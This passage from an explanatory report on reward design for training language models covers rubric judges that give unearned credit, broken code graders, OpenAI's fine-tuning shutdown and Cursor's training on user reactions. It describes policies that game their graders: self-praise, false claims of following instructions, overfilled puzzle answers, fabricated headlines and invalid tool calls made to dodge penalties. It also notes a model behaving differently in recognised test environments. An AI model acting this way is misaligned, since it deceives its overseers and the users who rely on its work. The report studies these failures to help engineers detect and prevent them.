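Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran into the second problem when they trained a model to write research plans for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model read published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. They then trained Qwen3-30B on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Only the judge could see the criteria, which made judging a plan easier than writing one.

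Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient when they marked criteria directly, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking anything. For each criterion, the judge also had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific or avoiding unnecessary cost, and name any that were broken. A criterion counted as met only if that part broke none of them. These steps made the judge stricter, and the list of weaknesses brought its marks closer to those of a stronger model.

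Early plans also grew much longer during training. The researchers responded by capping the final plan at 750 words and subtracting a full point from any plan that exceeded the cap or lacked the required tags:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{number of criteria}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{plan breaks the format}]$$

Since the first term can't exceed 1, a plan over the limit could never receive a reward above zero. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

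Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 per cent of the time and rated it better at meeting the goal's requirements 77 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than most rubric studies offer, because people who knew the subject made the final judgement. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36 per cent of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44 per cent, under a cap that limited the number of words but not the number of steps.

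The judge's scores did not reflect this decline. The marks it gave for cost and effort improved throughout training, while those given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse. After about 120 steps, the two models' overall scores also began to diverge, and the researchers chose the version from step 100. They could do this only because a stronger model was available to check the judge's scores. They note that a company training one of the most capable models would need human experts for this.

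### Credit for content that is missing

Other experiments examined how judges come to give responses unearned credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only the general remarks, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing the general remarks did.

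In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

One such mistake can make training reinforce a response it should discourage. Suppose three responses in a group should score 0.5 and a fourth should score 0.4, but a false credit raises the fourth to 0.6. The group average is then 0.525, so the fourth response has a positive advantage even though it is the worst. With correct scoring, the average would be 0.475 and its advantage would be negative.

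In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, tracked these false credits through training. They trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and on science questions. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

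| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical) | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected (medical) | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected (science) | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score after medical training | 29.3%, at step 200 | 31.6%, at the last measurement |

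By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent progress in each interval was false. This was hard to predict from the 83 per cent agreement rate, because that rate was measured only on the original model's responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by type. In 36 per cent, the response met only some of the criterion's several requirements. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response did not state. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. Summary B's 72-hour deadline could earn credit this way even if the criterion specified 24 hours. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors, and in nearly the same proportions.

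Policies can also learn to claim that their responses follow the instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested several rubric-trained policies on exact instructions. One policy claimed in 228 of 1,200 responses that it had followed them, yet it broke 63 per cent of the rules about capital letters. On another instruction test, its accuracy rose by 12 points when the checker also accepted responses that passed once their first line, last line or bold type was removed, so much of the lost accuracy came from what the policy had added around its answers. None of the other policies did this on a similar scale.

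Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) added a known bias to the reward to see how much harm one such weakness can do. In one run, a second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response praised itself. Training on medical questions without this bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task.

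On the instruction-following task, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and one for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, whereas self-praise was rarer in good ones. The researchers suggest that models learn to exploit a bias sooner when the biased feature already accompanies good responses, but they base this on only six successful cases.

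### A rubric that leaves out the faults

A more accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three panel models to compare responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. The trained policy was rated better on 85.8 per cent of prompts when the panel used the rubric, but the original model was rated better on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

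The rubrics help to explain this result. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that check whether a statement is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6 per cent of the first kind to 42.5 per cent, but the share it satisfied of the second kind fell slightly. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

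All the judges in this comparison were language models, and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would have prevented the decline. But the finding fits the insurer's example, where four of the five criteria check whether a summary contains something and none checks whether it is true. It also fits the machine-learning experts' view that the trained research plans covered more but were less feasible.

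### What an audit can find

Scale AI says its rubrics are "consistent, transparent, and auditable", and that a company can trace every reward back to criteria that people understand. This is partly right. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort tens of thousands of errors by type because the judge had marked each criterion separately and explained each mark. A reward model trained on preferences gives only a number. In the insurer's case, a lawyer who read the five criteria alongside Summary B would soon see what was wrong with the first criterion.

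The legal model's reward was harder to trace because the judge gave an overall score instead of a weighted sum of the marks. Scale also received separate marks, but they don't determine the score, so an auditor can't tell how much a missing citation lowered it. A company that values auditing more than a small gain in performance has a reason to use the weighted sum.

Even a readable rubric can contain mistakes that nobody notices. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, each with a pitfall weighted at −1. The medical pitfall describes an error, saying that the response "does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. The science pitfall instead describes correct behaviour, saying that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. If a judge marks both literally, the negative weight punishes correct behaviour in the science rubric. The positive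 weight of 0.9 that the researchers used for weighted sums would reward the error in the medical one.

An auditor also can't tell from the criteria alone what a policy will do to satisfy them, so an audit has to include the responses and their marks. The insurer could have a specialist check 100 criteria that the judge has just started marking as met, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel, and repeat the check several times during training. Human markers need instructions too, because Goel and colleagues found that their experts tended to mark a criterion as met if a plan addressed it at all.

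### Pitfalls, stronger judges and changing rubrics

Adding pitfalls may not fix a rubric that rewards only content. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the policy scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench with or without them. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric in advance can't easily predict which mistakes matter. If those rubrics mixed the two ways of wording a pitfall, that could be another reason. Weir and colleagues' results suggest that penalties work better when they come from errors the model has made. The insurer could train the model briefly, have specialists read the highest-scoring summaries, and write pitfalls for the faults they find, such as "Gives no deadline that differs from the contract's".

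A stronger judge reduces false credits, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs it roughly halved the fall in overall quality. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, too much for marking every response. Training a small model specifically to apply rubrics may help. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on tests of judging while being up to nine times smaller.

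Fan and Yoon use a stricter judging procedure. The judge gives each criterion three scores and counts only the lowest: whether the response meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. A separate small model then tries to answer factual questions using only the response, which tests whether the response contains the facts. Together with revisions to the rubric during training, these checks raised accuracy on a test of biomedical questions by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed judge and rubric.

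In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) revise the rubric at every training step. A language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into new criteria. This produced gains of up to 8 per cent over fixed, human-written rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

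Automatic revision of a rubric weakens the case for auditing it, because the final criteria are no longer the ones the experts approved. Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the judge's marks closer to a set of reference marks. The insurer could also require a specialist to approve each new criterion.

Yang and colleagues keep the full rubric but ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of its criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the results. Without this change, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions peaked at 67.5 per cent and then fell by more than 21 points, while its reward stayed high. With half the criteria ignored, the score peaked at 69.8 per cent and fell by about 16 points. Stopping near the peak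 would therefore have helped much more than ignoring criteria and training to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the peak without a stronger judge or human experts. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then compare how probable it finds those responses with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The measurement requires the policy's probabilities for each word, which a company has if it trains an open model on its own machines. It also tracks the panel's rubric scores, so it would not have shown that responses were becoming longer and less accurate.

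## Graders written in code: an Amazon Nova training run and OpenAI's closing service

When a computer can check the result of a task, a company can write its grader as a program and avoid the leniency of LLM judges. But the program can contain bugs, and even without bugs it can reward the wrong behaviour. Amazon engineers ran into both problems while training Nova Lite 2.0, one of the company's language models, to ask questions before writing code. They described the work in *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge*, which AWS published in August 2026.

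### Asking questions before writing code

People often leave out details when they ask for a program, and a language model may fill the gaps with guesses. The engineers built 500 programming tasks in which guessing should fail. In each task, the model receives a short, incomplete request, and a simulated user who has the full specification reveals a detail only when the model asks. Each turn, the model either asks a question or submits code. Submitting code ends the rollout, and a program then runs the code against hidden unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does.

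The insurer could train a claims assistant in the same way. A simulated customer would write that the kitchen has flooded, and would mention a burst pipe only if the assistant asked where the water came from.

AWS advises companies to combine a reward for the outcome with rewards for useful behaviour along the way and penalties for known faults. The outcome that matters is passing the tests, but a model seldom passes them early in training, so rewarding only that outcome gives it little to learn from. Rewards for behaviour are easier to earn, though a model can sometimes earn them without making progress. The Nova reward is a weighted sum of four components.

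| Component | Weight | Value | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | Share of the hidden tests that the code passes | 0 to +1.0 |
| Asked before coding | 0.6 | 1 for asking on the first turn and later submitting code, 0.6 for asking later and then submitting, otherwise 0 | 0, +0.36 or +0.6 |
| Guessed immediately | 0.4 | −1 if the first turn is code | 0 or −0.4 |
| Loop penalty | 0.2 | −0.5 when the final turn nearly repeats the one before it (over 80% similarity) | 0 or −0.1 |

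The model gets credit for asking questions only if it eventually submits code. Without that condition, it could avoid wrong answers by asking questions indefinitely, much as the model behind the coding tool Cursor learned to avoid making edits.

However, no component directly checks whether a question was useful. A model that asks an irrelevant question and then submits worthless code scores 0.6, the same as a model that guesses immediately and passes every test, which gets 1.0 for correctness and loses 0.4 for guessing. Only the correctness component separates useful questions from useless ones, so the design depends on that component working.

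### GRPO with four attempts

Amazon trained the model with GRPO, the method behind most of the rubric studies. In symbols, the advantage of an attempt with reward $R_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four attempts at one task. Two ask first and two guess, and none of the code passes a test.

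| Attempt | Correctness | Asking | Guessing | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (asks) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 |
| 2 (asks) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 |
| 3 (guesses) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 4 (guesses) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.1 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Training makes the attempts that included a question more likely and the guesses less likely.

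Correctness has no influence on this update. Raising its weight from 1 to 100 would leave all four rewards as they are. A correctness score of 0.7 for every attempt wouldn't help either, because it would raise each reward and the average by the same amount. The advantage can be split by component to show why:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_k w_k\,(c_{ik} - \bar c_k)$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the value of component $k$ for attempt $i$, $\bar c_k$ is that component's average within the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. If a component has the same value for every attempt, the bracket is zero and the component adds nothing, whatever its weight.

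Now suppose the two attempts that asked a question produce code that passes 80 and 20 per cent of the tests, and the two guesses each produce code that passes 10 per cent. The rewards are 1.4, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.3, and the advantages are about +1.37, +0.55, −0.96 and −0.96. Training favours the attempt whose question led to better code.

### An earlier reward that taught the model to guess

In an earlier version of the reward, the model got no bonus for asking questions unless its code also passed the tests. The engineers had also added a bonus for short conversations. Training collapsed, and the model learned to guess on its first turn every time.

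To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the bonus for a short conversation is 0.2 for one turn and 0.1 for two, and no code passes. The two attempts that ask earn 0.1 each, and the two that guess earn 0.2 each. The advantage is then −1 for each attempt that asks and +1 for each that guesses, the reverse of what the engineers wanted. As with the two contract summaries, the small gap in reward does not weaken the update.

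Once all four attempts are guesses, each earns 0.2. Every advantage is then zero, so the model has nothing more to learn from. AWS also reports this end state, in which the average reward stopped changing and the advantages went to zero.

The engineers responded by rewarding questions even when the code failed and adding the penalty for guessing. The bonus for short conversations does not appear in the new reward.

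### A correctness score that never changed

With the new reward, the share of rollouts in which the model asked a clarifying question rose from about 34 to 96 per cent, but the correctness of its code barely changed. The engineers found that the correctness scorer had returned the same value for every attempt, so the most heavily weighted component of the reward had contributed nothing to training.

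AWS lists several ways this can happen. The test program may call a function by a different name from the one in the model's code, an import may fail, or an error in the set-up may stop every test before it checks anything. The scorer then returns 0 for good and bad code alike. The overall reward still rises, because the model is learning to ask questions, and the usual training charts look normal.

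Learning to ask also removed most of the remaining training signal. If the model asks in 96 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, all four attempts in a group will ask about 85 per cent of the time. The penalty for guessing then doesn't distinguish between them. The loop penalty and the timing of the question might still do so, but neither measures whether the code works.

AWS also warns that an easily earned reward can keep a model from learning from another, and says that the correctness reward could not change the policy once the reward for asking questions had reached its maximum. That can't be the whole explanation, because a scorer that always returns the same value can't change the policy at any stage. AWS credits better measurement with fixing the problem but gives no results from a run with a working scorer. Its account is good evidence that a component can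 fail unnoticed, but it does not show that teaching a model to ask questions improves the code.

The broken scorer might also explain the earlier collapse. AWS attributes the near-zero correctness in that run to the difficulty of the tasks, but a faulty test program would have produced the same figure, and AWS does not say when the fault began.

### Finding a component that has no effect

AWS's main recommendation is to record how much each component varies within a group, as well as its average. An average correctness of zero could mean that the tasks are hard, but if the values within every group are identical, the component is not training the model, whatever the reason.

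The standard deviation of correctness has to be calculated within each group of attempts at the same task, then averaged over groups, because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. If the model passes every test on each attempt at an easy task and fails every test on each attempt at a hard one, average correctness across the two tasks is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. That looks healthy, but all the variation is between tasks, so the average within-group standard deviation is zero.

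AWS also advises engineers to sort transcripts by the score of the component they suspect, because sorting by total reward can hide a component that isn't working. Another check is to remove a component and train again. If nothing changes, the component had no effect. Recording the variation and reading transcripts take little effort, but retraining takes another full run. AWS's companion guide, *Deploying Multi-Turn RL Infrastructure for Amazon Nova on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, puts the running cost of the hardware at roughly 786 to 1,180 dollars an hour. At that rate, a day of training with a broken scorer costs about 19,000 to 28,000 dollars.

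A company can catch many of these faults before training starts by scoring one correct and one deliberately wrong answer for each task. If the insurer's database stores a clause as "4.2" and the model writes "clause 4(2)", a program that requires an exact match will mark every letter wrong. Staff could find the mismatch in a few minutes by running the program on ten letters they know to be correct.

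The scorer should also report its own failures separately from low scores. AWS's sample scorer returns 0 when the test program times out or cannot start. A company that copies this code can't tell from a score of 0 whether the model wrote bad code or the test program broke.

Running code that a model has written is also risky because the model may happen on code that interferes with the test. AWS advises companies to deny such code any passwords or network access, limit its time and memory, and check that the expected number of tests ran. AWS's sample program also prints its results after a random marker, so that the model can't forge them by printing its own score. However, the marker and the hidden tests are in the same file as the model's code, which could open that file and read both. AWS presents the sample only as an illustration, and a company using it would need to run the tests from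 a separate process that the model's code can't inspect.

### OpenPipe's email agent

OpenPipe, a company that builds tools for training language models, also rewarded its model for finishing quickly, and got the result it wanted. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's email. Corbitt's team began with prompted models, partly to find bugs in the search tools before training. It then trained Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

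The team built realistic inboxes from about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were made public after it collapsed. A language model read 20 emails at a time and wrote questions that those emails answered. Corbitt says the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to the edited version of Corbitt's talk, it is listed as GPT-4.1 in the project's own write-up. After removing unrealistic questions, the team had a few thousand, each with a known answer. An LLM judge, rather than code, compared the agent's answer with the known one. This left little for the judge to decide, but the team still had to adjust what the judge counted as correct.

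The trained model answered 96 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent for OpenAI's o3, the best of the prompted models, so it made 60 per cent fewer errors. A thousand searches cost 55 dollars with o3, 8 dollars with o4-mini, and about a tenth of the o4-mini figure with the trained model. Training with GRPO on a single graphics processor cost about 80 dollars in computing time, according to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025). It also took a week of work from an engineer who already knew reinforcement learning, which at most companies would cost far more than the computing time.

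Correct answers earned most of the reward, but the team added about eight smaller components. One favoured answers that needed fewer searches. The agent averaged more than six turns per question early in training, but by the end it needed fewer turns than any of the prompted models.

A similar bonus had ruined the early Nova run. OpenPipe's run probably avoided this because about 40 per cent of its model's answers were already correct at the start. If every question were equally hard, all four attempts at a question would fail about 13 per cent of the time, and most other groups would contain both right and wrong answers. The share of failed groups would be higher if some questions were much harder than others. On Amazon's tasks, however, correctness was near zero in almost every group, so the bonus for brevity decided which attempts the training favoured.

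Another component concerned made-up answers. The agent earned most for a correct answer, less for admitting that it didn't know, and much less for a wrong answer. The gaps between these rewards determine how sure the agent should be before it answers. If $p$ is its chance of being right, answering earns more on average when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{don't know}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

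With invented rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Lowering the reward for a wrong answer to −3 raises that threshold to 75 per cent. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the agent should always guess. The insurer could use the same calculation to decide how heavily to penalise a letter that denies a claim before an engineer has inspected the damage.

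Corbitt reports that the trained agent invented answers less often than any prompted model. But the team had written every question from an email that contained the answer, so this result doesn't show what the agent does when the answer isn't in the inbox.

Corbitt also describes two projects in which a model exploited its grader. In one, a colleague trained a model to solve Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The reward rose sharply at about step 40. The model had put every word into every group, and the grader gave it a perfect score because the grader's code didn't check that each group held only four words.

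In the other project, Corbitt trained a reward model on titles from the technology site Hacker News and their votes, then trained a policy to write titles that would score well. The titles seemed to improve for about a thousand steps. Then the reward jumped, because the policy had started giving every article the title "Google lays off 80% of workforce." Corbitt solved the problem by adding an LLM judge that compared each title with its article and penalised unsupported claims.

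In both projects, a sudden jump in the reward gave the team a reason to look at the outputs. Amazon's broken scorer produced no such jump, so engineers need to measure each component even when the reward is rising steadily.

### OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service

OpenAI offered to run the training for companies without engineers to build all this. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer supplies the prompts and a grader. The only model customers could train this way was o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025.

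The grader could check for an exact match, measure how similar two texts were, run the customer's own Python code, use another model's score, or combine these methods. In OpenAI's example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and a short explanation. Half the reward comes from an exact match on the label, and half from GPT-4o's comparison of the explanation with the policy and a reference answer.

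OpenAI advises customers to make their tasks guess-proof, so that a model cannot earn a high reward by luck. Its own example falls short of this, because a random choice among three labels is right a third of the time. Suppose four attempts all give worthless explanations but one happens to pick the right label, so the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the lucky attempt would have an advantage of +1.73, and training would make its bad reasoning more likely.

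To make the answer harder to guess, the insurer could ask the model for the clause and the amount payable instead of "covered" or "not covered". It should also check how often each answer occurs in its data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns that if one label is much more common than the others, the model may learn to give it every time. If 90 per cent of the insurer's past claims were covered, a model that always answered "covered" would be right on 90 per cent of them without reading any.

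OpenAI also tells customers to test the model before training it. Training can't improve a model that always fails or always earns the top score, because its scores don't vary. The same lack of variation stopped the early Nova run. Qualified experts working separately from the same information should also reach the same answer. If they often disagree, OpenAI suggests rewriting the task or splitting it into clearer parts.

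OpenAI recommends a gradual score instead of pass or fail, whereas NVIDIA advises companies to start with a score of 1 or 0. Partial credit helps when most attempts fail, because it separates a near miss from a hopeless answer. A company can start as NVIDIA suggests and add partial credit if complete successes are too rare for the model to learn from.

The service saved a copy of the model at each validation step and kept the three with the highest reward on the customer's validation prompts. The grader used in training also produced that reward, so if the model had learned to exploit the grader, the three copies kept might have been the worst affected. OpenAI warns of such exploitation and tells customers to inspect the model's answers before using it. A customer could also pause training to save a copy and test it on other prompts.

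### What customers reported

Ambience Healthcare sells software that writes notes of medical appointments and suggests diagnosis codes for them. It used OpenAI's service to train a model to assign codes from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. ICD-10 has tens of thousands of codes, so a model is very unlikely to guess the right one.

In a press release, Ambience Healthcare (2025) claimed a 27 per cent relative improvement over 18 board-certified physicians. At least four expert clinicians had agreed on the correct codes for each test case. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, citing OpenAI, reported a lead of 12 points. If 27 per cent refers to the score, the two figures imply about 44 out of 100 for the physicians and 56 for the model. If it refers to the reduction in errors, the scores would be about 56 and 68. The trained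 model still made many errors on either reading.

Ambience reported these figures itself, and OpenAI's start-up fund is one of its investors. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of the training, because Ambience did not report how o4-mini performed on the same cases beforehand. Physicians are not the only relevant standard, since hospitals also employ specialist coders.

The other case comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. OpenAI claimed, according to VentureBeat, that Harvey improved its F1 score for extracting citations from legal documents by 20 per cent. F1 combines the share of extracted citations that are correct with the share of correct citations that the model finds. The trained model matched GPT-4o's accuracy and ran faster. The speed may have been the more useful result for a company choosing a model.

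Outside tests were less favourable. *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, by TensorZero, which sells software for building with language models, compared the service with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on data extraction, coding and retail customer service. TensorZero found that reinforcement fine-tuning cost 100 to 700 times as much and called the results "complicated". The comparison used o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

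### The wind-down from May 2026

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. The software company Tessl links the decision to newer general models that reduce the need for fine-tuning, and contrasts it with a 2025 report in which OpenAI called fine-tuning "the tailored option". The dates below cover both the platform's closure and the retirement of the models customers had trained on it.

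| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Training for organisations that had never used the platform |
| 2 July 2026 | Training for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, as scheduled in August |
| 30 November 2026 | The service for storing and running evaluations |
| 6 January 2027 | All new training jobs |
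| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including fine-tuned ones |

OpenAI promised that fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models. In early August 2026, its *Deprecations* page listed 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, the page no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. o4-mini was the only model customers could train with reinforcement fine-tuning, so that part of the service appears to have ended more than two months before the platform's official closing date.

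Existing customers who had stayed active could still create supervised fine-tuning jobs in mid-November. But a model based on GPT-4.1 that finished training on 6 January would run for only eight days before the January shutdown. OpenAI gave notice of that shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It also says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

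In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on training them would be wasted. Much of it would be, because OpenAI does not give customers the parameters of its commercial models, and the customer can't run the trained models elsewhere without them.

### What a company keeps when a host closes

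The company keeps its prompts, its reference answers and any grader it wrote in ordinary code. It also keeps its test cases if it has copies outside the host's systems. OpenAI is also closing the service that stored the evaluations of each training run, so a company that had left its records there needed to export them before 30 November.

A grader that relies on another model is harder to move. In OpenAI's security example, the version of GPT-4o that scores the explanations shuts down on 14 January 2027. A company can copy the instructions or a rubric to another judge, but the new judge may be stricter or more lenient, so a score of 0.8 may no longer mean the same thing. Before training with the new judge, the company should have both judges score a few hundred past answers while the old judge still runs, and have experts review the answers on which they disagree.

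The tests may be worth more than the training data, since a newer model might do the task without training. The insurer should first try the new model with a good prompt on the claims it has set aside. If training is still necessary, the insurer should run the grader on the new model's letters before starting. A stronger model may pass so many checks that all its attempts earn the same score, or it may make mistakes that no check covers.

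### Services that still offer reinforcement training

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its platform, Foundry. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still listed this kind of training for o4-mini. Foundry pauses a job when the cost of training and grading reaches 5,000 dollars, which limits the damage from a faulty grader. The limit no longer applies once the customer resumes the job. Microsoft also plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, about 11 weeks longer than OpenAI, but only companies that had started fine-tuning these models on Foundry by the end of March 2026 will benefit.

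AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite, with either code or an LLM judge as the grader. The 66 per cent in the title is AWS's own figure and compares trained models with their untrained versions. According to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, the service added two open models in February 2026, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

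*Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (AWS, 2026) announced a training service for tasks that take several turns, such as asking questions before writing code. The service charges only for the tokens it processes and supports Nova Lite 2.0 and three open models, including GPT-OSS 20B. If the service closes, a company using an open model can train a copy on its own machines or move to another host. Nova Lite 2.0 is available only from Amazon, so a company that trains it depends on Amazon, as customers who trained o4-mini depended on OpenAI.

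## Users' reactions as the reward: Cursor's coding model and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

A company with many customers can use their reactions to the model's work as the reward, instead of a grader. Customers may keep the work, complain about it or press a thumbs-up button. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described training a model on such reactions, and in each case the model developed a fault that the reactions did not penalise.

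### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in language models. Its first model trained on live use was Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next change. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor, so the company has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept. Cursor reported that after this training Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

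Composer does larger jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code at a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor extended live training to this model. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

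Other evidence supports that concern. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies hardly varied, the training reward stayed high even though the agents became less robust. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model behaves differently when it recognises a fake environment.

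Each cycle of live training takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if no result has become significantly worse. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that the process uses thousands of graphics processors.

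Because the cycle is short, users are almost always reacting to the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to earlier versions would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels in rounds, and these cycles are similar, with users supplying the labels. The reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

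Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change | Another way to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% | Attempting only easy edits |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Users giving up without complaining |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | Doing less work per request |

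The last column lists possibilities, not findings. For the first, suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and the model edits code for all of them. Users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the hard ones, which is 72 plus 8, or 80 of the 100 edits. If the model stops attempting the hard requests, users keep 72 of its 80 edits. The share kept rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but users get eight fewer useful edits.

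Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Changes this small take a lot of traffic to detect. If 10 per cent of conversations originally contained a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would bring the figure to 9.7 per cent. A test would need about 142,000 conversations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall. Cursor can easily collect that many, but an insurer that sends 2,000 claim letters a week would need more than two and a half years to fill both groups.

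### Two ways for Composer to avoid a penalty

Composer works by calling tools, such as a command that reads a file, and an invalid call does not run. Cursor originally left responses with invalid calls out of the training data, so these responses never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

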